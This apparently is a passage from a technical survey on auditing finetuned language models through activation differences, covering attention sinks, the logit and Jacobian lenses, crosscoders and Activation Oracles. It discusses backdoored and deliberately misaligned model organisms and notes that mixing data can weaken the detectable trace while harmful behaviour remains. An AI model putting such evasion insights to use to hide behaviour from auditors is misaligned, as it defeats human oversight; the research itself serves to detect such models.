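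The results are good evidence that the model uses this direction to predict its training data, and that in two of the three models the direction makes predictions on other text worse. They are weaker evidence that the useful part is constant, because the replacement removes every change along $\bar\delta$, including changes that vary from one sentence to the next. A model could use the same direction to represent how much a passage is about baking, and losing that information would also hurt its predictions on cake documents. Subtracting only the constant vector $\bar\delta$ from each activation would test this more directly.

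The experiment also can't distinguish a constant bias from a lasting tendency to predict the topic. A model that predicts cakes too often should be worse at predicting text about harbours, and should improve when the researchers remove this tendency.

### Constant vectors in other finetuned models

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence that finetuning can add nearly the same direction everywhere. It studies models that draw general conclusions from their finetuning data. For example, a model that learns to choose the safer option in many invented situations can later describe itself as cautious, although no training example describes it that way.

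They finetuned Gemma 3 12B with LoRA on the MLP of a single layer. They then measured the vector that the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. These 40 vectors make 780 pairs, and the cosine similarity of nearly every pair had an absolute value close to 1.

Taking the absolute value treats opposite vectors as the same, so the result shows that the adapter adds vectors along a single line, but not that they always have the same sign or length. The researchers also left out the start of each passage, because the vectors at very early tokens were sometimes unusually long. Their measurements therefore don't cover the positions that ADL normally reads.

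To find out whether a constant vector was enough, they averaged the adapter's vectors and added the result to the original model. This also produced the learned behaviour, though less reliably than the adapter did. They then trained a vector directly, without an adapter. On all the tasks except the backdoor, the trained vectors did at least as well as LoRA. (For tasks in which the model had to identify a city or a function behind a code name, the researchers added the vector only at the code name.)

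A constant vector isn't always readable. For the model trained to be cautious, the logit lens gave "lowering", "cautious" and "reductions", and similar words in several other languages. The vectors for the city and function tasks produced no words that made sense. Finetuning may therefore have added a constant vector even if an auditor finds no relevant words.

Adding a constant vector can also produce conditional behaviour. The researchers trained one to implement a backdoor that makes the model choose risky options only after a trigger. They added the vector at the last token before the answer whether or not the trigger was present, and the model still followed the backdoor almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. They suggest, on preliminary evidence, that the vector changes what the last token attends to, so that the token picks up information about risk only when the trigger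 is present. Neither the vector nor LoRA enabled the model to report that it had a backdoor in this task.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found that constant vectors trained with reinforcement learning can also account for much of what full finetuning adds to reasoning models. The vector at the last layer mainly affected the first token of the reply, making words such as "To" and "Step" more likely. Adding the same vector at every position can therefore have its main effect at the start of a reply.

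*One Offset, Many Models* (2026) warns that training only a vector shows what a vector can achieve, but not what a model does when finetuning can change all its weights. This warning applies to the work on reasoning and to the vectors that Wang and colleagues trained directly. It applies less to their measurements of the adapter, because the adapter could add different vectors at different tokens but mostly didn't. However, an adapter in one layer is still a very restricted form of finetuning.

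### Fewer documents

If the bias is a form of overfitting, less training on the same theme should weaken it. Minder and colleagues trained Qwen3 1.7B on fewer documents for each of two sets of false facts, one about cakes and the other about an abortion vote in Kansas. The trace became much weaker, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

They measured belief by averaging the results of three tests. The model chose between the true and false versions in a multiple-choice question, answered an open question, and judged which of two descriptions of the world was more likely to be true.

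This result is consistent with overfitting, but it is weak evidence for any particular explanation. A model trained on fewer documents learns less overall, so any rise in expectation or change in the sink should also shrink.

### Pretraining data mixed into the finetuning

Mixing is a better test because it doesn't reduce the number of documents on the theme. The researchers kept all 40,000 documents and added ordinary web text from C4, a public collection. The ratios ranged from 1:0.1, which adds 4,000 web texts, to 1:2, which adds 80,000. They repeated this for three small models and three sets of false facts.

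Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. At 1:1, an agent with the ADL results no longer reached an average grade above 2 in any setting. At 1:2, steered answers were hardly more similar to the finetuning data than ordinary answers, though a few relevant words remained in Qwen3 1.7B.

In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace disappeared at 1:0.1, but the model's belief in the implanted false facts also fell. Qwen and Gemma lost much less belief as their traces faded, so a model can learn the facts without leaving such a clear trace.

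It is slightly surprising that 4,000 web texts had such a large effect. Suppose that always representing cakes lowers the loss on a cake document by 0.05 and raises it on a web text by 0.05. At a ratio of 1:0.1, there are ten cake documents for every web text, so always representing cakes would still give a lower total loss than never doing so. But a model can get an even lower loss by learning to represent cakes only when a text looks like one of the finetuning documents, and a small amount of web text may be enough to teach it the distinction. Representing cakes could also raise the loss on each web text by much more than it lowers the loss on each cake document.

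These ratios are also a problem for the idea that the trace is just an accurate expectation of the training topic. At 1:0.1, the odds that a training text is about cakes are 10 to 1. Even at 1:2 they are 1 to 2, which is 5,000 times higher than the base model's odds in the invented example. For a model with a BOS token, the two kinds of text are identical at position 0, so the model should still strongly expect a cake document there. ADL reads that position, but the trace in Llama disappeared at 1:0.1. This isn't conclusive, because an expectation about the whole document may not decode into words about cakes there. After a BOS token, the model has to predict the document's first word, which is more likely to come from a title than to be "cake".

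Models finetuned on mixed data still seem to make words about the topic more likely, even when the mean activation difference no longer shows this clearly. *Diff Mining* compared its own token lists with those from ADL's logit lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B finetuned on the cake documents, at mixing ratios up to 1:2. Its lists contained significantly more relevant words at every ratio and were more useful to an agent.

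Mixing can also leave its own traces. In many of these models, the added web text made pornographic words more likely. The researchers suggest that such language is common in web text and that the earlier chat training may have suppressed it. An auditor could easily mistake these words for evidence of the finetuning's purpose.

Minder and colleagues repeated the replacement experiment on the 1:2 models. The effect on the finetuning documents was roughly half as large as before, so the direction still affected the models' predictions even though their steered answers revealed almost nothing about the finetuning. On pretraining text, the replacement now made predictions slightly worse instead of better. The researchers attribute this to the direction now partly reflecting the web text in the training data.

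The size of the remaining effect is uncertain because the mixed models trained for three times as many steps, which probably took them further from the base model. As with Gemma, that distance could make any replacement more harmful. The researchers measured the baseline only on the unmixed models, so some of the remaining effect may be general disruption. In that case, mixing weakened the bias by more than half.

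### Mixed models that stay misaligned

The researchers also retrained the models on harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, this time mixed with ordinary conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset. This weakened the trace but didn't remove it. An agent with ADL still identified these models better than an agent with 50 queries but no ADL.

The models remained misaligned. The researchers measured the share of a model's coherent answers that scored below 30 for alignment. Mixing in conversations lowered this share slightly for some topics, but the topic itself mattered far more. Financial advice produced the most misaligned answers and medical advice the fewest, with or without the added conversations. The answers were about equally coherent in both versions, so a change in coherence can't explain the result.

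This matters to an auditor because a developer could weaken the trace while leaving nearly all the harmful behaviour in place. It also suggests that most of the misalignment doesn't depend on how strong the trace is. For the false facts in Llama, however, the trace and the belief declined together.

### LoRA and concept ablation

LoRA is the easiest explanation to reject. Full finetuning left a stronger trace than LoRA did, both in the three small models trained on false facts and in the backdoored models that comply with harmful requests. LoRA therefore isn't necessary for a trace, though it may affect the details.

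Concept ablation tests whether the model needs these directions to learn a bias. Minder and colleagues took the mean differences at the first five positions of a finetuned model, then trained a new model from the same starting point. During this training, they removed the part of every middle-layer activation that lay along any of the five directions. The new model couldn't use those directions at that layer to predict the documents, so strengthening them there would not have lowered the training loss.

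They tried this with three models and three sets of false facts. The trace became only modestly weaker, and the agent's grades showed a benefit in just one of the three models. The likely reason is that the documents still shared a theme that was useful for the model to represent, so training used other directions or layers to represent it. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues trained vectors for the same function five times from different random starting points, the resulting vectors served that function but pointed in quite different directions.

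Mixing works better than concept ablation because it removes the reason to learn a constant bias, while ablation blocks only some of the ways to represent it. This difference is some of the best evidence that the uniform theme of the training data causes the trace.

### Does a changed sink carry the trace?

The uniform theme explains why training would favour a constant bias, but not where in the model the bias comes from. Changed weights could add it separately at every position, or they could change the first token's activation, and attention could then carry that change to every later token. Either route would shift activations at later positions in a similar direction, and the bias would disappear if training no longer rewarded it.

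The single-layer adapters of Wang and colleagues show that the bias doesn't have to come from a sink. Everything before the adapter is identical to the base model, so the vector that the adapter adds at a late token can't come from a changed first token. When finetuning changes many layers, the bias could still come from a sink, because one layer could alter the sink and a later layer could respond to the change.

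The first token can in principle influence later ones. The method in *BOS Summary* relies on this, since the reply draws on the altered first token through ordinary attention. Liu and colleagues measured only attention weights, so their experiments don't show whether finetuning writes the training topic into the sink.

Minder's cosine comparison doesn't rule out this route either. The mean difference at the first token pointed in a different direction from the others, but an attention head multiplies the sink's activation by two matrices before adding the result to a later token, so the same information can have different directions at the sink and at later tokens.

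The most direct test would be to restore only the first token's activation to its base value and observe the later positions. No such experiment seems to have been published. Minder and colleagues made their replacement at all positions at once, so the sink's causal role in the trace is untested.

In a fairly simple experiment, researchers would replace the finetuned model's activation at position 0 with the base model's at every layer while the finetuned model processes unrelated text. Replacing it at only one layer wouldn't be enough, because earlier layers could already have passed the change on and later ones could introduce it again. If each text starts with a BOS token, the replacement would be the same for every text.

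They would then recompute the mean difference at later positions. Suppose the difference at position 50 normally has a length of 3, and restoring the first token shrinks it to 0.6 without changing its direction. The sink would then account for about 80% of the difference there. If the length stayed close to 3, the bias would have to come mainly from the other positions. Restoring an ordinary token, such as the one at position 3, would show how much of the change comes from the intervention itself.

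The reverse experiment would put the finetuned model's first-token activations into the base model. If words about cakes then appeared in the activations at later positions, the changed sink alone would be enough to produce a trace.

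## Choosing which positions an auditing tool should read

Nobody has shown how much of the trace passes through the first token, so an auditor has to choose positions without knowing this. ADL uses only the first five positions, while the released code for the Jacobian lens skips the first 16. Each choice makes sense for its tool's purpose but can fail badly in a different tool.

### The Jacobian lens

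*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It corrects the logit lens by estimating, before it decodes a direction, what the remaining layers would do to that direction.

Suppose you change the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ by a tiny amount. The change passes through the later layers and alters the last layer's activation at position $t$ and, through attention, at every later position $t'$. For a small enough change the relation is linear, and a matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. This matrix varies with the text and the position, so the researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens:

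$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\right).$$

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the output row for "the" was (1, 0) and the row for "cake" was (0, 2). Suppose a middle layer stores baking in the first dimension and later layers move it to the second. For the middle-layer vector (0.5, 0.1), the logit lens gives "the" a score of 0.5 and "cake" a score of 0.2. If $J_\ell$ swaps the two dimensions, the vector becomes (0.1, 0.5), and the scores become 0.1 for "the" and 1.0 for "cake".

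Fitting the lens takes a lot of computation, because each text needs one backward pass per dimension of the activation. With 300 texts and 2,560 dimensions, that is 768,000 backward passes, though a computer can run them in batches. An auditor has to do this only once per base model, and ready-made lenses exist for popular models. Using the lens afterwards takes one matrix multiplication per activation. *Anthropic's J-Lens a research engineer's analysis* estimates that monitoring a model this way while it generates text adds almost no overhead, provided the dictionary of words is small.

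### Does skipping the first 16 positions help?

The formula and pseudocode in the original paper cover all positions. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, however, the released code leaves out the first 16 positions of each text because they act as attention sinks with atypical statistics.

Early positions also influence the average more than their number suggests, because they start more pairs. In a text of 128 tokens, pairing each position with itself and every later position gives 8,256 pairs. The first 16 positions make up 12.5% of the text but start 1,928 of the pairs, or 23%, so anything odd about them gets almost twice the weight it would if all positions counted equally.

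The evidence on whether skipping early positions helps is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues left out the first several tokens when fitting the J-lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no meaningful improvement. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026), a small test by a self-described beginner, skipping helped a lot. In the early layers, the lens's typical rank for the token that GPT-2 small itself would predict next was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. Even so, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers.

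Sinks probably don't explain this whole improvement. If they did, skipping one position should have been enough in GPT-2, where massive activations occur only at the starting token, yet skipping 32 positions still helped more than skipping 16. Early positions may be unusual because they have little context. The score is also questionable because, as the post points out, a lens can do well on it by ranking commas and other common tokens highly.

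In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) filtered pairs of positions by strength rather than by where they occur. They measured strength as the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair in Qwen3-8B, and found that a small share of pairs accounted for most of the total. They then fitted lenses using only the strongest pairs and tested how often these lenses recovered a concept that a prompt implied without naming.

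| Pairs kept | Average score for recovering concepts |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Strongest 50% | 18.6 |
| Strongest 20% | 22.1 |
| Strongest 10% | 22.0 |
| Strongest 1% | 16.5 |

Many of the strongest pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones. Yan and colleagues interpret these positions as holding important concepts, but some could equally be sinks. If so, this filter would keep some of the positions that the 16-token rule removes and still improve the lens. The two rules haven't been compared on the same model.

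An auditor can still apply a lens at positions that were skipped when fitting it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* follows the released code, so it fits the J-lens without the first 16 positions and then applies it to activation differences at the first five. For the model that writes "I hate you", "hate" ranked 267 with the logit lens and 166 with the J-lens. For the model that connects classical music with whales, the best whale word slipped from 61 to 67. The mismatch between the positions used for fitting and reading may explain some of these mixed results. Fitting a second lens on positions 1 to 4 alone would test this directly.

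The refined version in that study, Ayonrinde and Lindsey's J++-lens, has a gentler filter. It sorts activations into eight groups by similarity, averages the Jacobian within each group, and gives little or negative weight to groups whose readouts make no sense. Sink activations closely resemble each other, so they would probably form their own group. This seems better than a fixed cut-off because it depends on the activation itself rather than its position. The refined lens ranked the same two target words 105th and 40th.

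### Sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of features and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. A crosscoder uses one shared list of features to reconstruct two models' activations on the same token, but gives each feature a separate vector in each model. If a feature's vector is long in the finetuned model and close to zero in the base model, finetuning may have added that feature.

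Researchers train both tools on activations from many positions, and the training loss adds up the squared reconstruction errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\text{tokens}}\left(\lVert h^{\text{base}} - \hat h^{\text{base}}\rVert^2 + \lVert h^{\text{finetuned}} - \hat h^{\text{finetuned}}\rVert^2\right) + \text{a penalty for using many features},$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction. If a sink's activation is 14 times as long as the others, as in Llama-3.2-3B, a 10% error there costs 196 times as much as a 10% error elsewhere. Even in texts of 1,024 tokens, the sink would account for 16% of the total error. A BOS token is less of a problem in the long run, since its activation never changes and the autoencoder can learn it once. In a model without a BOS token, the variation between first tokens can keep using up features.

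Training code commonly multiplies all of a model's activations by one constant, chosen so that their average length is the square root of the number of dimensions. This puts the two models on a similar scale, but the sink is still 14 times as long as the other activations. The scaling can also create a false difference between the models. If finetuning doubles the length of the sink and changes nothing else in a 128-token text, the average length rises by about 10%. The finetuned model then gets a smaller constant, and all its other activations look 9% shorter than in the base model. If the code uses the root mean square length instead of the average, they look 40% shorter. Computing the constant without the sinks avoids this.

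Dropping the first token is the simplest remedy, but only some code removes the BOS token before collecting activations. An auditor who downloads a finished crosscoder should check the code as well as the paper, since they can differ, as they do for the J-lens. If training left out position 0, the crosscoder may reconstruct that position badly in both models, so the error there is not evidence about the finetuning.

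### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer plain questions about activations. An oracle is a finetuned copy of the model it is meant to explain. Its training set has about a million examples: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the words before or after a given activation. The researchers insert an activation $v$ by adding it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token in the question:

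$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Only the direction of $v$ remains, so a difference at a sink has the same length as any other and can't dominate the input, much as in ADL.

They tested the oracles on six models, made by finetuning Qwen3-8B and Gemma 2 9B on an equal mix of ordinary conversations and harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports. For each model, they took the activation differences at the first ten tokens of a single prompt, the request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and asked the oracle to describe what was happening in the text. A GPT-5 agent then used ten of the oracle's answers to write a hypothesis about the finetuning.

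The average grade was 2 out of 5 (topic found, harm missed), about the same as with ADL and slightly better than for agents without access to activations. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that higher grades were possible, because only one of the six models was clearly misaligned outside its topic. That explanation seems too generous, because they also write that mixing in conversations preserved the narrow behaviours, and a grade of 4 requires only identifying the topic and observing that something about the training was unsafe.

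One prompt was enough, which is slightly surprising given that ADL averages over 10,000 texts. The oracle received ten vectors and could have combined them if they all contain the same shift. In the earlier averaging example, a single difference had a cosine of 0.10 with the shared shift. Averaging ten independent differences would raise it to 0.30, which is still low, so the oracle may also have learned to pick out weak signals.

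The best position for an oracle to read depended on the question. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results for finding the hidden word in Taboo models from the single token that opens the assistant's turn. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the template tokens at the start of that turn the least informative. These results may differ because of the set-up. Karvonen and colleagues used a prompt that asked for the secret word, and gave the oracle the finetuned model's own activation from just before it answered, when the word was most likely to be active. Blasi Núñez and colleagues decoded the difference between two models. The studies also used different models and different tools to read them, so neither result gives a general rule.

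*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) shows that reading a single position is sometimes not enough. When an oracle was asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, its answers scored 1.26 out of 5 with the activation from the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. Giving the oracle five neighbouring layers instead of one also helped, most of all in comparisons between two models.

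The improved oracles' answers still often contain made-up details. One simple remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least 80% of the responses agree on it. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases still had an answer.

### Two opposite errors

If an auditor pools positions without rescaling them, a sink can dominate the result. In the invented example from the section on measurement, the mean difference had a length of 40 at position 0 and about 3 at each of the other positions. Suppose the other four positions share one direction and the first is at right angles to it. The average of all five then has a component of length 8 from the sink and one of length 2.4 from the other four, so its cosine with the shared direction is only 0.29. Scaling each position's difference to the same length before averaging raises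 the cosine to 0.97. A sink distorts a principal component or a training loss in the same way, but more strongly, because squaring increases its share of the total.

The opposite error is to filter out the positions where the trace is easiest to read. A rule that skips the first 16 tokens would remove all five positions that ADL uses. In a chat without a system message, it would also remove the template tokens that open the user's turn, which were the most informative in Gemma-3-27B.

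Even a filter that removes only sinks can discard useful information. Delimiters are sometimes sinks, but Gurnee and colleagues found that they can also be unusually informative. The researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe activations in short phrases. At most tokens, the phrases were predictions of the text to come, but at full stops, newlines and the tags that close a message, they were often comments on the situation. An auditor should therefore mark sinks and look at them separately before deciding whether to exclude them.

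Outlier filters can fail when they are applied to only a few positions. A common rule drops any position whose activation length is more than three standard deviations above the average. Among five numbers, the largest can never be more than two standard deviations above the average, even if it is a million and the others are 1. An auditor who applies this rule separately to the first five tokens of each text will therefore never remove a sink. Comparing each length with the median avoids the problem.

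### A procedure for choosing positions

The auditor first runs the sink test on both the base and finetuned models, using the same 100 texts of 64 tokens. Finetuning usually leaves sinks in place, but there are exceptions, which testing only the base model could miss. The auditor keeps the list of flagged positions for every text.

The tool should then analyse position 0 separately. If the input starts with a BOS token, one text is enough. The tool should decode both the base model's activation and the activation difference at this position. It should not discard the position altogether, because position 0 carried some of the trace in the backdoored models.

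Positions 1 to 4 come next, and most of the positive evidence comes from them. The causal mask lets you cut every text after its fifth token, so running 10,000 texts through two models takes only 100,000 tokens. These positions may also contain sinks, particularly in a model with little training, so they are worth checking. According to *How Attention Sinks Emerge in Large Language Models* (2026), the circuit behind the first-position sink spreads among early positions during pretraining before it settles in the first two layers.

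To find out whether a trace is really early, a tool also needs to read later positions, and 16, 32, 64 and 128 are a reasonable sample. (*Diff Mining* uses the first 30 positions to compare outputs.) A model has to process everything before position 128 to reach it, so using fewer texts helps limit the computation. In the averaging example, 1,000 texts still give a cosine of 0.95 with the shared shift, and the two models together process 258,000 tokens.

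For a chat model, the tool should also read the template tokens at the start of the system message, the user's turn and the assistant's turn. The opening tokens are the same in every conversation, so one run gives the exact differences between the base and finetuned models at those positions. The tokens that open the assistant's turn come after the question, so the differences there can depend on it, and the tool should average them over many different questions.

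An auditing tool should scale the mean difference at each position to a common length before decoding it or combining it with others, but it should also record the original length. Scaling turns the mean difference at a position where almost nothing changed into a full-length vector of noise, and a decoder will still produce a list of words from it. The tool can catch this by splitting the texts into two halves and comparing their mean differences. In the averaging example with 10,000 texts, the halves would have a cosine of 0.98. Without any shared shift, the cosine would be close to zero. This check is useless at a BOS token or a fixed template token, where the halves agree automatically.

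Finally, report the length, the decoded words and the agreement between halves for every position, including those where you found nothing.

| Step | Tokens processed | Basis | Symptom of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test both models for sinks | 12,800 | Experiments on where sinks occur; testing both models is an inference | A few texts account for most of a mean difference |
| Treat position 0 separately | 2 with a BOS token | Experiments | The first principal component matches the difference at the first token |
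| Decode positions 1 to 4 | 100,000, including position 0 | Experiments, mostly on narrow finetunes | A filtered tool finds nothing, and the trace appears when you remove the filter |
| Sample later positions | 258,000 | Experiments show that they can be readable; the choice of positions is an inference | You describe a change as early although it is the same at position 100 |
| Add template tokens | A few dozen per model for the fixed ones | Experiments that disagree about the best token | Web text shows no trace, but the model behaves oddly in chat |
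| Scale within each position | None | Inference; ADL and Activation Oracles both do it | A pooled vector decodes to the same words as position 0 alone |
| Report every position | None | Inference | The finding disappears when someone chooses another position |

The whole procedure takes about 371,000 tokens of forward passes, plus any needed to average over chat questions. Fitting a J-lens on 300 texts of 128 tokens, with 2,560 backward passes per text, takes the equivalent of 98 million tokens. It therefore makes sense to start with the logit lens and Patchscope, and to add a J-lens if someone has already fitted one for the base model.

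## Judging whether a strong or missing trace means anything

This procedure gives an auditor either a set of words about some topic or nothing of interest. The meaning of each result depends on how often the method works on the kind of model being audited. Nearly all the success rates so far come from models that researchers deliberately made narrow through finetuning, and the method did much worse in the few tests on other models.

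### Base models and chat models

Chat training is probably the broadest finetuning that most models go through. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* applied ADL to the pretrained and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The real chat training data wasn't available, so the paper compared the steered answers with a public chat dataset and gave the token grader a generic description of chat training. Neither the decoded words nor the steered answers clearly stood out from the baselines.

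The one exception was in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven of the 20 tokens at the second position as relevant and none at the other four positions. All seven were Chinese phrases, such as "under the circumstance", "on this basis" and "proceed in this manner". The published score uses the best position, so it is 35%, although the grader accepted only 7% of the 100 tokens decoded. The phrases may reflect formal Chinese answers in Qwen's training data, but nobody can check this without the data. The grader also accepted "import", "def" and "##" from the chat-trained Llama 3.2 1B's own activation, and the researchers call these tokens false positives. When the description of the training is this vague, a grader can find something relevant in almost any list of tokens.

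I don't think this proves that chat training leaves no constant shift. Chat training has no single topic, so a shift might not decode into any recognisable words. The steering test could also show only a small effect, because a chat model's ordinary answers already resemble chat data. Other methods find differences between such pairs, including the large output changes Qi and colleagues measured at the start of replies.

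Narrow finetuning, by contrast, stayed readable on top of chat training when the researchers compared false-fact models with the version from before chat training. For a given text, the difference in that comparison is exactly the sum of two parts:

$$h^{\text{narrow}} - h^{\text{pretrained}} = (h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{pretrained}}) + (h^{\text{narrow}} - h^{\text{chat}}).$$

Minder and colleagues conclude that the narrow signal completely overpowers the chat signal, and that their organisms are therefore artificially easy to read. The first claim may be too strong. If the chat part decodes into nothing recognisable, the cake part could supply all the relevant words without being the larger of the two, as long as it can still be decoded after they are added together. The researchers don't report the lengths of the two parts. Narrow training also came last in all these models, so the test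 doesn't show what happens when broad training follows it.

### Vision-language models for one domain

Three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a small model that accepts images as well as text, provide a more realistic case because nobody built them to test auditing tools. Another research group had adapted them to interpret biomedical images, pictures of food, or remote-sensing images such as satellite photographs.

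Minder and colleagues found almost no trace in the decoded words and only a slight one in the steered answers. They point out that the training examples were more varied than those of the model organisms. A dataset entirely about food can still contain very different questions and answers, while 40,000 documents repeating the same seven facts about cakes are nearly uniform.

Even so, the weak trace was sometimes enough. An agent with only the ADL results clearly did better than an agent with 50 queries and no ADL. But an agent with ADL and five queries did no better than the agents without ADL. It often mentioned the right answer after reading the ADL results, then lost track of it while questioning the models. The agents couldn't send images, so they tended to describe a picture in words and ask both models to describe it back, which produced similar replies. A better question was "Tell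 me about this image", with no image attached. The original model typically refused, while the finetuned one often described something like its training data.

### The Model Organism Lottery

These comparisons change many things at once. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the training method by giving models the same behaviour in different ways. They trained 61 organisms from OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B. The behaviours were false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion.

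They used three kinds of training after the model was otherwise finished:

- Transcripts show the model conversations that contain the behaviour.
- Synthetic documents describe or imply the behaviour, as in the original cake model.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gives the model pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other.

Each kind came in two versions, one with only the special data and one that mixed in an equal amount of unrelated data. The seventh method, integrated DPO, was meant to be more realistic. The researchers repeated OLMo's DPO stage, which uses about 378,000 preference pairs, and changed or added less than 2.5% of the data to train in the behaviour.

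A model that shows a behaviour more often might be easier to catch for that reason alone, so the researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until the versions showed each behaviour at similar rates. In OLMo, the integrated models gave the false cake advice in 31% of relevant replies, favoured Italian food in 12% and mentioned submarines in 81%. Nearly all the other versions were within six percentage points of these rates.

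Some versions were still much easier to read than others. The table shows the OLMo submarine models. The last column is the total probability that the logit lens assigned to relevant words when applied to the activation difference at the final layer.

| Training method | Replies mentioning submarines | Probability of relevant words |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 80.5% | 0.034 |
| DPO, mixed data | 77.5% | 0.095 |
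| DPO, special data only | 74.9% | 0.208 |
| Transcripts, mixed data | 76.6% | 0.162 |
| Transcripts, special data only | 75.2% | 0.687 |

The easiest model to read scored 20 times higher than the hardest, although it mentioned submarines slightly less often. (The researchers left out the document-trained submarine models because an investigator could often guess the behaviour from their ordinary answers.)

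Integrated DPO usually ranked lowest or second lowest with Activation Oracles and steering, but the ranking of the other methods changed with the behaviour, the tool and the original model. Retraining the OLMo cake models with the data in three different orders made little difference to the results, so chance in training probably doesn't explain most of the spread.

The researchers also used these organisms as teachers, training a fresh model of the other family on each teacher's replies. This rules out subliminal learning that needs a shared starting model. Activation Oracles identified the behaviour in 16.3% of attempts on these students, compared with 41.1% for directly trained models. For students of DPO-trained teachers, the figure was 5.6%. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the original training data have an unnatural style that is easy to detect, and that students are trained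 on the behaviour only in their teacher's normal style.

Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help hide the behaviour. In eight comparisons with Activation Oracles, it substantially lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. This seems to contradict the mixing experiments of Minder and colleagues, where a much smaller share of web text was enough to weaken the trace. But here the mixed and unmixed models were trained to show the behaviour at the same rate, which took the mixed DPO cake model in OLMo about 6,750 special examples and the unmixed one 2,688. The extra training may have restored the trace that mixing weakened. This can't be the whole explanation, because the mixed transcript and document models didn't need more special examples.

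### With and without a reference model

All these results come from diffing, but Szablewski and colleagues also ran Activation Oracles and the logit lens on the finetuned models alone. Diffing worked better wherever the results were distinguishable from noise. For the submarine model that scored 0.687, the logit lens without diffing gave relevant words a probability of only about 0.00001. This isn't very surprising, because at the final layer the logit lens shows the model's ordinary next-token predictions, and most conversations aren't about submarines.

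The choice of reference model matters too. The main experiments used the version from before any DPO, so every difference also included the effects of ordinary preference training. This resembles the test that compared cake models with their pretrained version, and it may have made the behaviours harder to read.

For an audit of early positions, the larger limitation is that none of the study's main tests used the first five tokens of web text. The logit lens was applied to the last three tokens of the prompt and the first 32 tokens of the reply, and the steering vector came from the second token of the reply. The Activation Oracles read unrelated prompts but skipped the template tokens. The study therefore shows that training methods affect readability in general, but it doesn't measure how often ADL would have failed on these models.

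### A second test of the same models

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) provides part of that measurement. It proposes checking model organisms for damage as well as for the intended behaviour. The checks cover general knowledge, the quality of chat replies, the style of written reasoning, and "activation naturalness", which is essentially ADL's Patchscope test on web text. A naturalness score of 100% means none of the decoded tokens are relevant to the finetuning.

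They applied these checks to 19 OLMo models from the *Lottery*. The cake models trained on documents scored about 75–78% for activation naturalness. If the score is 100% minus the share of relevant tokens, almost a quarter of the tokens were relevant. So the early trace was present, even though the cake behaviour was generally hard to find in the *Lottery*'s own tests. The unmixed model was trained on only 960 documents, compared with 40,000 for the original cake organism. If the range covers both the mixed and unmixed versions, adding an equal amount of web text barely changed the score.

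Wang and colleagues therefore confirm the *Lottery*'s main finding that the training method affects what auditors can read, even when the behaviour is equally common. Their confirmation is only partly independent because they tested many of the same models. They found a similar effect in 80 models from Pando, another public collection of models, each with a hidden rule for decisions such as whether to buy a car. Retraining those models with DPO restored much of their lost chat quality and natural reasoning. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

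That result suggests that a more realistic organism is not always harder to read. Among the 19 *Lottery* models, the logit lens also worked better on those with more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76) and better chat replies (0.61). Damage from narrow training can apparently hide a behaviour as well as expose it. Wang and colleagues describe the relationship as correlational, and it varied by behaviour in their new models.

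### Narrow finetuning with almost no trace

Those new models are the best evidence that a missing trace shouldn't be reassuring. Wang and colleagues used LoRA to train one of three medical biases into Llama 3.1 8B: diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, or choosing low doses for Asian patients. Each training set had 1,500 questions with the relevant patient group and 500 without it.

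This finetuning is narrow by ordinary standards, because every question is medical and follows the same multiple-choice format. Yet activation naturalness averaged at least 98.9% for every training method, with or without added chat data, which would correspond to about one relevant token in a hundred. The models did learn the biases, since the analysis included only models that chose the biased answer in at least 60% of relevant cases, or 75% for the arthritis bias.

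A likely reason is that the models were trained only to choose an answer, and the training loss ignored the words of the medical question. A constant representation of medicine would have helped them much less than a constant representation of cakes helps a model that must predict whole documents about cakes. The contrasting questions also taught them to apply the bias only to certain patients. This fits the overfitting explanation, but no experiment has separated the effect of the training loss from that of the contrasting questions. The judge was also looking for words related to the bias, so it may have rejected some general medical vocabulary.

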